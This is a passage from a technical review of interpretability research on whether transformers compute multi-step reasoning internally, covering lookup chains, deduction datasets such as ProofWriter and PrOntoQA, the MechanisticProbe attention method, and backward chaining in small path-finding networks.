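| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
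| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models Greenblatt tested were at or near chance on four steps. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information but give the model more positions to compute in. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 and 18 per cent. Its results are also less certain. Its reasoning mode cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress written reasoning indirectly and could not fully rule out hidden text.

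Greenblatt also put the tables in the prompt, so the model could look up values instead of recalling them, much as in the original task. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every two-step and three-step problem and more than 75 per cent of the four-step problems.

These models are no longer the strongest. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does much better than they do on serial tasks without written reasoning, including chains of lookups. It estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time this way probably take people 15 to 40 minutes. The same evaluators had earlier forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

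Smaller models can fail even at two-step lookups. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The models read three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then had to give a birth year that took two steps to find. Guessing gets a third of the answers right. Only the largest transformers got about half right, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. So on questions like these, a probe of a model that size may find no chain because the model has not computed one. The models that do compute long hidden chains are mostly closed, so outside researchers can't probe them.

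### Chains learned in fragments

In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) tested whether a network trained only on pieces of a chain uses the right earlier value. Each letter in their task has a number, and fixed rules connect some of the letters. If *B* is always *A* + 1 and *C* is always *B* + 2, then *A* = 100 gives *B* = 101 and *C* = 103. Training sequences contain short pieces of the chain mixed with unrelated letters, as in `A=100, Z=3, B=101, H=1`. Test sequences contain the whole chain, and the network writes out every value.

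Without an example in the prompt, a three-layer transformer computed almost every value correctly but could not predict which letter came next. One example of the full chain corrected the order, even though no full chain had appeared in training. This worked when the training pieces were at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain.

To see which values the network used, Yin and Wang stopped it at the equals sign after a letter, such as `C=`. They replaced one earlier number with a random one and trained a linear probe to recover the replacement from the hidden state. The probe recovered the parent's value (here *B*) 74 to 84 per cent of the time. It recovered other letters' values 9 to 12 per cent of the time on training sequences and 2 to 5 per cent on test sequences.

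The high scores for the parent are weak evidence by themselves, because a network about to write *C* = 103 must hold 103 in some form, and a probe can easily learn to subtract 2. The low scores for the other letters are better evidence. In a test chain, those letters include earlier ancestors such as *A*, from which the network could have computed *C* directly by adding 3. With the random replacements, computing *C* from *A* gives a different result from computing it from the parent, and the probe found little trace of *A*. The low scores also imply that the probe was not simply reading any number in the text.

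### Values without branches

Lookup chains are among the best tasks for testing whether a probe can read intermediate values. A probe can't work out from the layout or the names that *g* turns 000 into 010. Unlike arithmetic, a random table has no pattern for a linear probe to exploit, so the probe could compute the values itself only by memorising the entries. Researchers can check for memorisation by leaving some entries out of the probe's training data. They should leave out several from each one-to-one table, because a single missing entry can be inferred from the other seven.

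Lookup chains are much less useful for testing whether a probe can recover structure. Every result comes from the one before it, so a probe with that rule built in would get every link right on every problem without using any information from the network. Yin and Wang's unrelated letters make this slightly harder, because the preceding letter is not always the parent, but the correct structure is still a single chain.

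The computation tree in Wang and colleagues' second task has one fork. The network recalls an attribute of two entities, such as their ages, and says which is greater. It learned to look up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers. It succeeded even with facts it had never compared in training, because neither lookup needed a second copy of the facts. A probe on this task would have to link both values to the answer and not to each other. But the fork is in the same place in every question, so a probe could learn that shape too. Testing whether a probe can recover a tree requires problems whose branches vary, as in nested arithmetic and deduction.

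## Deduction problems with gold proofs

A deduction can branch because one rule may need two or three conditions, and the branches differ between problems. The problems are also written in sentences, so they are closer than digits and brackets to the ordinary text that researchers want to probe.

### How ProofWriter builds a problem

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced the generator used for ProofWriter. The generator randomly draws up to 16 facts and 9 rules in logical form, applies the rules until nothing new follows, and records how it derived each new fact. Half of its queries concern stated or derived facts and their negations, and the other half concern facts that have no proof. Templates then turn everything into English sentences, such as "All rough people are green".

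Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, reused this generator and published every possible proof with each problem. In one example, Erin is young, Dave is white, and Charlie is big and blue. Four of the rules are:

- blue → kind
- kind → young
- big and young → quiet
- young and not kind → big

The query is whether Charlie is quiet. Charlie is blue and therefore kind, kind and therefore young, and big and young and therefore quiet:

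```
Charlie is quiet              height 3
├─ Charlie is big             height 0
└─ Charlie is young           height 2
   └─ Charlie is kind         height 1
      └─ Charlie is blue      height 0
```

These statements allow only one proof, but some ProofWriter questions have more than 3,000. The heights also depend on how one draws the rules. Tafjord and colleagues make each rule a node between its conditions and its conclusion, which puts "Charlie is quiet" at height 6. Zhong and colleagues link the premises of a step directly to its conclusion, which puts it at height 3.

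Some queries have an incomplete tree or none. In ProofWriter's closed-world version, anything without a proof counts as false. Nothing proves that Erin is kind, so she counts as not kind, and from this it follows that she is big and then that she is quiet. One leaf of this proof, "Erin is not kind", does not appear in the text, so a probe that assigns heights to the sentences in the text cannot find it. The tree also omits the failed search for a proof that she is kind. In the open-world version, the answer for Erin is "unknown" and there is no tree. Provable queries from the open-world version therefore make the cleanest test.

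A model can answer a problem correctly and still write an incorrect proof. Tafjord and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on problems up to depth 3 to write the answer and proof together. On open-world problems of depth 5, it got 93.7 per cent of the answers right but only 35.1 per cent of the proofs. This gap is a reason not to infer a network's internal steps from its answers, although a written proof is not a record of those steps.

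### Invented words and a single chain

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA so that a model could not simply recall the answer. Its generator links concepts with invented names into a chain (every zumpus is a tumpus, every tumpus is a wumpus, and so on) and gives some of them properties. It then starts at a random concept and moves up the chain for a chosen number of steps. In one problem, Alex is a zumpus, and five steps lead to the conclusion that Alex is not hot.

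Each problem has exactly one proof if every step applies a rule to an individual instead of merging two rules into one. InstructGPT, a 2022 model, merged rules in about 2.4 per cent of the steps it wrote out for five-step problems with invented words.

Saparov and He also made versions with real words. InstructGPT did much better when the statements were true of the real world, and its accuracy did not fall between three and five steps. With invented words and the most general concepts first, it got only 54.5 per cent of the five-step proofs right. Saparov and He attribute the better results on true statements to background knowledge, which let the model skip steps. With real words, the network is therefore more likely to skip computing some nodes of the gold tree.

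Models can still use shortcuts when the words are invented. At first, only one sentence in each problem mentioned the queried property, and InstructGPT could answer almost perfectly by checking whether that sentence contained "not". Saparov and He therefore added a sentence that gives an unrelated concept the opposite property. Alex's problem, for example, contains both "Every yumpus is hot" and "Every dumpus is not hot".

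Like lookup chains, PrOntoQA's proofs have no branches, so they are a weaker test of whether a probe can recover structure. PrOntoQA also orders its sentences either up or down the chain of concepts. The six statements in Alex's proof appear in the reverse of the order the proof uses them, so a probe could order them by position unless the sentences were shuffled.

### Trees written by people

EntailmentBank, introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), uses real school science questions rather than generated ones. Three trained annotators wrote the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each question. For example, one step combines the facts that a mirror is a reflective object and that reflective objects reflect light to conclude that mirrors reflect light. The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps, though half the trees have only one or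 two steps.

The annotators tried to include everything a young child would need to know. A language model that already knows that mirrors reflect light doesn't need that step, so the step's absence from the hidden states would not be a failure of the probe. A second annotator reviewed each tree, but nobody listed other valid trees, so as an approximation Dalvi and colleagues treat the written tree and its reorderings as the only valid ones.

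| | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | EntailmentBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the tree | A program | A program | Trained annotators |
| Is it unique? | Not always, but the data list every proof | Yes, if each step applies a rule to an individual | No, one tree stands for all valid ones |
| Shape | Varies, with branches and reused facts | A single chain | Varies, with branches |
| Use of world knowledge | Little, since the facts are random | None with invented words | May supply the answer directly |

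### Statistical cues in logic puzzles

A network can score highly on generated logic puzzles without learning to deduce. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a format called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle gives some facts about Alice, such as "Alice is tender", and some rules with one to three conditions, such as "If quaint, then outrageous". The task is to decide whether another attribute follows. Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives, whose meanings don't affect the answer, and needs at most six steps.

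Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT is capable of solving these puzzles, by setting the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with places for three conditions and a conclusion, and fills any spare places with conditions that are always true. In each later layer, attention copies the truth value of every conclusion to the conditions that match it. The copied value *v* is between 0.8 and 1 if the condition holds and between 0 and 0.2 if it does not. The feedforward network then computes

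10 × [ReLU(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ − 2.3) − ReLU(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ − 2.4)],

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. If all three conditions hold, the sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any condition fails, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. This network solves every puzzle of up to ten steps.

The team then trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles from two samplers. Rule-priority sampling picks facts and rules at random and computes what follows. Label-priority sampling first assigns which attributes will be true, then picks facts and rules that fit those values. Either sampler can produce any puzzle in the format, and each supplied 560,000 puzzles, spread evenly over depths 0 to 6.

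| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-priority with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

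The figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score 50. The rules of logic are the same for every sampler, so a network that had learned them would not fail when the sampler changed.

This is partly because simple counts predict the answer. An extra rule can make more attributes provable but never fewer, so the answer is more often "true" in puzzles with more rules. It was "true" in 92.7 per cent of rule-priority puzzles with 80 rules. More facts also make "true" more likely, while longer rules make it less likely, because all of a rule's conditions must hold for it to apply.

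To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues balanced the answers for every count up to 80, which required generating 5.6 million puzzles to keep 560,000. When BERT was trained on ordinary rule-priority puzzles, its depth-6 accuracy fell from 95.5 to 88.3 per cent on balanced puzzles, so it had relied on the count. Training on balanced puzzles raised depth-6 accuracy on label-priority puzzles from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent, so the rule count explains some of the failure, but far from all of it.

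Removing several cues together costs much more. Suppose that a share *p* of the puzzles with a certain combination of features is true. To keep the same number of puzzles with that combination but make half of them false, a generator that samples and discards must produce

*k* = 1 / (2(1 − *p*))

times as many. For puzzles with 15 facts, *p* is 0.908 and *k* about 5.5. If the average statement also involves between 2.65 and 2.75 attributes, *k* is 20, and if there are also exactly 58 rules, it is 55.6. Since features can combine in countless ways, Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly remove them all.

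That drawback applies to sampling and discarding puzzles, but a generator can also build matched pairs. Changing "Charlie is blue" to "Charlie is white" makes the closed-world answer to "Is Charlie quiet?" false but leaves the number of facts, the number of rules and their lengths unchanged, so one extra puzzle removes all three cues. Other cues remain, such as the number of rules that apply at the first step. The general conclusion still holds because the text determines the answer, so some features of the text will always partly predict it.

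### Whether the cues undermine checks on probes

The counts that Zhang and colleagues identified predict a puzzle's answer, whereas a probe for structure predicts which statements the proof uses and in what order. Knowing that a puzzle has 58 rules does not show which of them belong to the proof. If researchers score the order of heights separately within each puzzle, a feature of the whole puzzle cannot improve the score. Such a feature can improve a score that pools heights across puzzles, because some counts may correlate with deeper proofs.

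The argument is a more serious problem for choosing which network to probe. BERT trained on rule-priority puzzles is usually right at depth 6, but it may not have worked through the proof, so a probe that finds no tree may be correct. Clark and colleagues' network, trained up to depth 3, got 97.6 per cent right at depth 5, but the test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles. Its scores of over 90 per cent on five of six variants of hand-written rule sets are better evidence of a general method. It would be sensible to test a network on a second sampler before probing it.

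The hand-built BERT would be a useful subject for a probe because we know its method exactly. It also shows a limit of the gold proof. The network derives everything that follows from the facts, whether or not the query needs it, and does not mark which intermediate conclusions belong to the query's proof. A probe that failed to separate those conclusions from the rest would therefore be describing this network correctly.

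Probes face a similar problem with cues about individual statements. A rule with one condition applies more easily than a rule with three, so it is probably more likely to appear in a proof. Researchers cannot remove every such cue either, but to check a probe they only need to measure the cues, which they can do with the usual baselines. There is no equivalent way to correct for what a network learned from counts during training. Balancing a test set also takes much less computation than balancing a training set. With a 55.6-fold surplus, researchers would generate 55,600 puzzles to get 1,000, which would take about 12 minutes at the speed that Zhang and colleagues report for a 40-core machine.

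### Cues in the sentences

Facts and rules are easy to tell apart in ProofWriter's templated English, where facts begin with a name or an animal and most rules begin with "If" or "All". In the one-step proofs that Hou and colleagues kept, the useful sentences are facts and a single rule, so a probe can determine every height from sentence type alone if the rule counts as the higher node.

The query also repeats words from its proof. One of Clark and colleagues' problems has ten facts about four people and asks whether Bob is green. Two facts name Bob and the proof uses one of them, so marking only the facts about Bob as useful is correct for nine of the ten. The word "green" also points to the last rule, "All rough people are green". The middle rule, "Big people are rough", shares no attribute with the query, so word overlap is better at finding the ends of a proof than its middle.

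Irrelevant statements may have no connection to the rest of the text. In Charlie's problem, neither "Dave" nor "white" appears in the query or the four rules. In Alex's problem, the word "yumpus" occurs only in the added sentence. Further facts about Charlie would be better distractors if they led through several rules towards "quiet" but left one condition of the last rule unmet.

Zhong and colleagues introduce another cue by appending each node's sentence to the problem text and reading the hidden states there. A given fact then appears twice and a derived conclusion only once, so if the network detects repetition, the probe can use that to recognise the leaves. One of their baselines uses the node's sentence without the problem text, so it can measure how much a probe can learn from the wording, but not the effect of repetition. Appending a paraphrase instead would weaken the cue.

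ParaRules, a companion dataset with 40,000 questions, replaces the templates with crowdworkers' paraphrases, such as "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". This makes a sentence's type harder to infer from its wording. However, some paraphrases merge three facts into one sentence, which no longer corresponds to a single node.

The shape of the trees can also be a cue. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) found that the right-hand branches in a dataset of logical formulas were much larger than the left-hand ones. Networks trained on it lost at least 25 per cent in accuracy on mirror-image formulas. A probe could exploit the same imbalance by always guessing that the tree branches to the right. Langedijk and colleagues rebalanced the data by swapping branches, which preserves a formula's meaning because every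 operator that joins two parts in the dataset gives the same result in either order.

### Tracing deduction with matched problems

Matched problems also help locate deduction inside a language model. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, as they wrote out proofs. Each step involved choosing a premise, deciding whether to stop adding premises, and choosing a rule. The models were least confident at the tokens that settled these decisions.

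For each problem, the team made a corrupted version in which a different token was correct. Let Δ be the model's score for the original token minus its score for the other one. Patching some heads from the original run into the corrupted run restores a share

(Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_original − Δ_corrupted)

of the original behaviour. For each decision, about 3 per cent of the heads were enough to restore nearly all of it when the model chose a premise or a rule, and roughly 60 to 85 per cent when it decided whether to stop. The heads that read facts and rules from the problem were in earlier layers, and patching the most important of them generally restored much less. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many heads carry the same information. If so, a probe that examines only a few heads could miss links that the model uses.

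The team also ablated about 3 per cent of the heads, drawn from all the roles. On the team's own problems, the share of correct steps fell almost to zero, far more than when random heads in the same layers were removed. The accuracy of one model, phi-4, fell to 41 per cent on ProofWriter and 35 per cent on PrOntoQA. With prompts in more natural language, accuracy on PrOntoQA was close to zero, although guessing between true and false would get half right. The models had probably stopped giving usable answers, so the drop can't be attributed to a loss of deduction alone. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that setting heads to zero can disturb a network in other ways. The patching results are therefore stronger evidence that these heads guide the choice of each step.

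The model in these experiments could read its earlier conclusions in its own text, so the experiments do not show whether a model builds the whole proof internally before answering. *A Implies B* (2025) traces how Mistral and Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters combine several facts in a minimal logic problem, and identifies a sparse circuit that computes the answer. The tree can vary little in a minimal problem, so the task is better for studying how a network deduces than for testing whether a probe can recover different trees.

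## Recovering the tree from attention

If a transformer follows a computation tree, attention has to carry each intermediate value to where the next step uses it, so the attention weights should reflect the tree. In 2023, Hou and colleagues built MechanisticProbe to look for the tree in those weights. They applied it to GPT-2 finding the *k*-th smallest number in a list, and to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA answering ProofWriter problems and school science questions.

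### How MechanisticProbe works

The method starts by discarding most of the attention weights. For a list of 16 numbers, each a single token, GPT-2's 12 layers of 12 heads produce 12 × 12 × 16 × 16 = 36,864 weights, nearly half of them zero because a token cannot attend to later ones. Hou and colleagues keep only the 2,304 weights at the last token, whose hidden state produces the answer. They then average over the heads in each layer, which leaves 192 values, 12 for each number in the list.

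In LLaMA's tasks a statement has many tokens, so the team also reduces all the attention weights between a statement and the question to one number per layer. Their text describes averaging over the statement's tokens and then taking the maximum over the question's tokens, but their printed formula takes the maximum both times. Suppose the statement and the question have two tokens each. One question token attends to the statement's tokens with weights of 0.10 and 0.02, and the other with weights of 0.04 and 0.06. The averages are 0.06 and 0.05, so the method in the text gives 0.06, while the formula gives 0.10. The team probably used the method in the text, since they explain that a maximum cannot separate statements that share many words, as ProofWriter's do. They also drop layers whose attention LLaMA can do without (13 of 32 for ProofWriter), which lowers accuracy by about 2 per cent.

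The probe then splits the problem in two:

*P*(*G* | *A*) = *P*(*V* | *A*) × *P*(*G* | *V*, *A*),

where *A* is the reduced attention, *V* the set of useful statements and *G* the gold tree. One classifier separates useful statements from useless ones. Another receives only the useful ones and predicts their heights. Both use nearest neighbours, which means that they find the labelled examples with the most similar attention weights and copy the commonest label. Hou and colleagues chose this method, which has no weights to train, to limit what the probe can learn by itself.

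Heights determine the tree only if it has a single node at every height above 0, as all the trees in these experiments do. In `[SM [MIN 4 7 ] [MAX 1 3 ] ]`, the four digits have height 0 and both inner lists have height 1, so the heights do not show whether the 4 belongs to MIN or to MAX. MechanisticProbe in this form cannot recover trees that branch this way.

Hou and colleagues then rescale each F1 with the formula given earlier, using an untrained network as the baseline. For the third smallest number, the classifier for useful numbers reached 95.61 on fine-tuned GPT-2 and 47.62 on the untrained network, so its score is

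(95.61 − 47.62) / (100 − 47.62) = 0.916, or 91.6 out of 100.

A probe that always answered "useless" would get an F1 of 44.8, so the untrained network's attention carried almost no information about which numbers mattered. Hou and colleagues call the untrained-network baseline a control task, but it keeps the real labels and changes only the network.

### GPT-2 and the *k*-th smallest number

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each *k* from 1 to 8, on about 980,000 lists each. The fine-tuned models answered 91 to 99.6 per cent of the problems correctly. Probe scores ranged from 77 to 94 for finding the useful numbers (the *k* smallest) and from 88 to 98 for heights. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 solved none of the problems, and the probe scored at most 26 for useful numbers and 21 for heights, so most of the pattern came from learning the task.

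In the lower layers the last token attended to the *k* smallest numbers, and in the top layers it attended only to the *k*-th smallest. The height score became high only at layer 10. With lists of 64 numbers and *k* up to 32, accuracy fell to around 15 per cent. The height score reached zero at a *k* of about 20, while the score for useful numbers stayed above 30. Hou and colleagues infer that the network first finds the *k* smallest numbers and then selects the *k*-th smallest from them, and that the selection step fails first as *k* grows.

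Copying is a simpler explanation for part of this result. The answer is a number in the list, so a network that copies it from there will attend to it late in the computation, however the network identified it. A high height score may therefore show little more than where the answer came from. The earlier attention to the *k* smallest numbers is better evidence for the tree, because copying the answer does not require it.

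To test whether the network uses these patterns, the team ablated heads. For each head, they measured how concentrated its average attention was on numbers of a particular rank and on particular positions in the list. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the 10 per cent of heads most focused on rank, but changed little when they removed the 40 per cent most focused on position, or even 90 per cent for *k* = 1.

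Hou and colleagues conclude that the network reasons by following the tree, but the ablation supports only the weaker claim that rank-sensitive heads matter. Any method of finding the third smallest number depends on rank, and none can benefit from position when the order is random, so these heads would matter whether or not the network first narrowed the list. Removing only the early attention to the *k* smallest numbers would have been a more direct test of whether the network follows the tree.

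### LLaMA on ProofWriter

For ProofWriter, LLaMA's prompt included four solved examples before each problem. The table covers one-step problems with different numbers of statements, and a version of LLaMA with fine-tuned attention answered all of them correctly.

| Statements | Accuracy, four examples | Useful statements, four examples | Heights, four examples | Useful statements, fine-tuned | Heights, fine-tuned |
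|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 | 48.1 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 83.8 | 40.1 | 96.4 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 77.6 | 32.7 | 93.5 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 77.9 | 21.1 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 80.0 | 15.8 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 94.4 |

As the number of statements rises from 4 to 24, the probe's score for finding the useful ones falls by almost four fifths, but LLaMA's accuracy falls by only 9 points. The probe's raw F1 at 24 statements is 53.3. If two of the 24 are useful, always answering "useless" gives an F1 of 47.8. The probe could therefore barely identify the useful statements, even though LLaMA still answered most of the problems correctly.

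LLaMA may have used a shortcut, or the reduction of the attention weights may have removed the evidence. LLaMA has 32 heads in each layer, so if one head gives a statement a weight of 0.64 and the others give it zero, the average is 0.02. Some heads are bound to give it almost no weight. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes heads in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, that attend almost entirely to the current token on a ProofWriter problem. Information can also travel indirectly. If a rule comes after the fact it needs, the rule's tokens can take in information from the fact, and the question then has to attend only to the rule. MechanisticProbe doesn't use attention between statements, so it would not detect that the fact was used.

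### Heights, or facts and rules

The height scores look much better. But in Hou and colleagues' example the rule is above the fact, so a classifier that can only tell rules from facts gets every height right on these one-step proofs.

The untrained baseline does not remove this cue. With four or more statements, the untrained network's F1 for heights was between 44 and 55, so its attention hardly distinguished facts from rules. A trained language model's attention can easily distinguish them, since it responds to words such as "if" whether or not the model uses the sentence in a proof. With only two statements, even the untrained network gave a perfect F1, presumably because of the sentences' order or length. The rescaled score in that case is 0 divided by 0, although the published results give it as 100.

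A simple control would be to train the height classifier to separate useless facts from useless rules. If it did as well on this task as on height, the height score would be measuring sentence type. Two-step proofs would also help, because they contain two rules that look alike but have different heights. Hou and colleagues left out the 7,215 two-step proofs in the cleaned test set as ambiguous, but a researcher could score the probe against both possible orders.

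Some evidence suggests that the height score measures more than sentence type. The team drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 problems and compared LLaMA's accuracy on each sample with its probe scores. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and at 0.27 with the score for useful statements. If the probe only detected which sentences are rules, its height score would have no obvious reason to correlate with accuracy. Longer problems could produce a correlation by lowering both accuracy and height scores, but the score for useful statements falls even more steeply with length and correlates only weakly with accuracy.

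The height score also predicted resistance to noise. Hou and colleagues negated one useless statement in each problem, which should not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by about 4 per cent where it was high. So LLaMA's attention to facts and rules is related to its success, but these comparisons do not show that attention carries out the steps of the proof.

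The layer-by-layer results are similar. The score for useful statements levelled off by layer 2, while the height score kept rising until the middle layers. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found the fact-reading heads in earlier layers, so this general order seems right. But the score for useful statements could also level off by layer 2 because the model is simply matching words in the question to words in the statements.

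On the ARC science questions, the probe scored 97.5 for useful statements and 61.7 for heights on one-step problems, and 96.5 and 53.4 on two-step problems. LLaMA answered only about 55 per cent of these questions correctly. So the probe found the useful statements almost perfectly on a task where LLaMA often failed, but scored 17 on the longest ProofWriter problems, which the fine-tuned version always answered correctly. The score for useful statements is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has worked out the answer.

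### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Attention can reveal more about the order of steps when the chain is longer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a small transformer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the 15 links between parents and children in random order, followed by a goal (a node without children) and the root. The output is the path from the root to the goal. In one tree, the root is 4, the goal is 9, and the links include 4→8, 4→13, 8→2, 8→11, 2→5 and 5→9, so the correct path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9.

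The computation tree differs from the tree in the input. Node 4 has two children, and the network has to determine which one leads to the goal, node 9. The easiest way is to start at 9 and go up, since every node has only one parent. The computation is then a chain with the intermediate values 5, 2 and 8, which the network has to complete before writing its first output, 8.

The network had six layers with one head each and found the whole path in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. Brinkmann and colleagues call its method backward chaining. In layer 1, attention copies each parent to the position of its child, so the position of the 9 in the link 5→9 also holds the 5. Layer 1 also copies the goal, 9, to the final position. In layer 2, the final position attends to the link whose child is 9 and copies the 5 from it. Layer 3 retrieves the parent of 5, which is 2, layer 4 retrieves 8, and layer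 5 retrieves the root. So the layer at which the final position attends to a link shows that link's place in the chain.

Linear probes confirmed the copying. A probe at the child's position identified the link with an F1 of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, the F1 after layer 1 was still only 0.19, because the parent's token comes before the child's in the text and cannot attend to it.

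Brinkmann and colleagues then tested the chain with causal scrubbing, a form of patching that should leave the answer unchanged if the hypothesis is right. The head in layer 4, for example, should contribute only the node three links above the goal, here 8. The team takes another tree with 8 in that place but different nodes elsewhere, and inserts the head's output from that tree. If the head contributes anything else that the network needs, performance should suffer. The share of performance that survives is

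(*L*_scrubbed − *L*_random) / (*L*_model − *L*_random),

where *L* is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and *L*_random is the loss from giving every token the same probability. For paths of up to five links, the share was close to 100 per cent for every head. This is much stronger evidence than the ablations in GPT-2, because it tests which node each head supplies as well as whether the head matters.

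### Paths longer than the network

Six layers allow only five steps up the tree, since layer 1 prepares the links, but paths can have up to 15 links. On longer paths, the first four heads still behaved as predicted and the last two did not. The network had also begun chains that climbed from other nodes in the tree, using positions no longer needed, such as commas and parents it had already copied. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Some of the chains begin before the network has read the goal.

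The last layers join the partial paths. If the final position holds the path from B through C to the goal, and a register token holds the path from A through E to B, combining them extends the path up to A in one step. A linear probe recovered the partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 of 0.93, but its labels came from the attention patterns, so the test was not independent of them. Patching gave separate evidence, as replacing the register tokens' states with states from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little on paths of five, and a substantial effect on longer ones.

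As a fallback, the network's last two layers also raised the scores of the current node's children and lowered those of nodes without children, which avoids some dead ends. This heuristic works well on long paths because 16-node trees with a long path have few branches. The network therefore follows the gold chain on short paths and combines partial chains with the heuristic on long ones. A probe like MechanisticProbe, which reads attention only at the last token, could recover the short chains but would miss the computation at the register tokens.

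Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) repeated the experiment in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* and confirmed the mechanism. They found that the published code counted correct tokens instead of complete correct paths, but their network still got 99.9 per cent of complete paths right. They also found a surface cue in the generated trees. A parent off the correct path always had a lower number than its child, so any parent with a higher number than its child had to be on the path.

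Removing the cue did not change the backward chaining. But in a variant where the network only had to say whether the goal was reachable, removing the cue lowered accuracy after 50 passes through the data from 80 to 90 per cent to 50 to 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50. So training on the full path, and not only the size of the network, seems to have led it to learn the chain.

### A proof that training can find the chain

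The chain is easier to learn if the network can write it out. Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer network without feedforward parts found only 54 per cent of paths from root to goal, but 99.7 per cent when it could write them from goal to root, because each output then needs only one lookup. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can find this solution in a transformer with one layer and one head.

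In their model, every node *i* has a vector *aᵢ*, and a link is a column holding its parent's vector above its child's. If the current node is *u*, the attention score of a link whose child is *v* is

score(*v*, *u*) = *aᵥ*ᵀ *B* *aᵤ*,

where *B* is the matrix that training adjusts. The network should attend to the link whose child is *u* itself and output its parent. It does so if the score is a large number α when *v* = *u* and 0 otherwise. A tree with 31 nodes has 30 links, and the root and the goal add two more columns. At the first step the correct link then receives the weight

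*e*^α / (*e*^α + 31),

which is 3 per cent at α = 0, 83 per cent at α = 5 and 99.9 per cent at α = 10.

The theorem starts with *B* at zero, so that attention is uniform. It assumes that the node vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that the training trees are perfect binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. Gradient descent then raises the matching scores and keeps the others small. To bring the training loss below ε, it needs a number of steps of at most the order of

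(*mS* / ηε) × log(*Nm* / ε),

where *m* is the depth of the trees, *N* their number of nodes, *S* the number of possible nodes and η the size of each training step. Yang, Huang and colleagues also proved that the error on any other tree built from the same nodes, whatever its shape, approaches zero with enough training. The network thus learns the lookup rule instead of memorising paths.

A similar result has been proved for paths from the root to the goal, using two attention heads. The network writes the path from the goal up to the root, then copies it in reverse. One head finds the next node, and the other keeps track of the direction and switches it at the root.

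The theorem shows that attention can learn the individual step up the tree from training on correct paths. It applies to a one-layer network that outputs each node and takes it back as input. Brinkmann and colleagues' network instead climbs the tree without outputting the intermediate nodes, using a different layer for each step, so the proof does not cover it. Whether gradient descent reliably stacks such steps across layers remains unproven, and the evidence is still experimental.

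### Deeper graphs from attention

Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, went further in recovering a computation from attention, because their method builds a graph for each input without being told which links to expect. Their small transformers, with six layers and one head per layer, received a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path between them. The method works as follows:

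1. Set each attention weight to zero, or raise it to the largest weight in its row, and mark it as important if this changes the output or a later important weight enough.
2. Replace node names and remove position information in the input, one at a time, to find out what each important weight depends on.
3. Starting from the first layer, keep the weights that depend only on information that earlier steps have delivered, and discard those that do not lead to the output.

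In the resulting graphs, each node's state seemed to hold the set of nodes reachable from it, and attention merged these sets. If node 1 can reach 3 and node 3 can reach 5, a merge records that 1 can reach 5. As in the pairing method for the light switch, the distance covered can double at every layer instead of growing by one step. Kim, He and colleagues looked for an unbroken sequence of merges along the path in 2,000 inputs, with up to 20 steps of search. They found it for almost all inputs in the trained networks but not in an untrained one.

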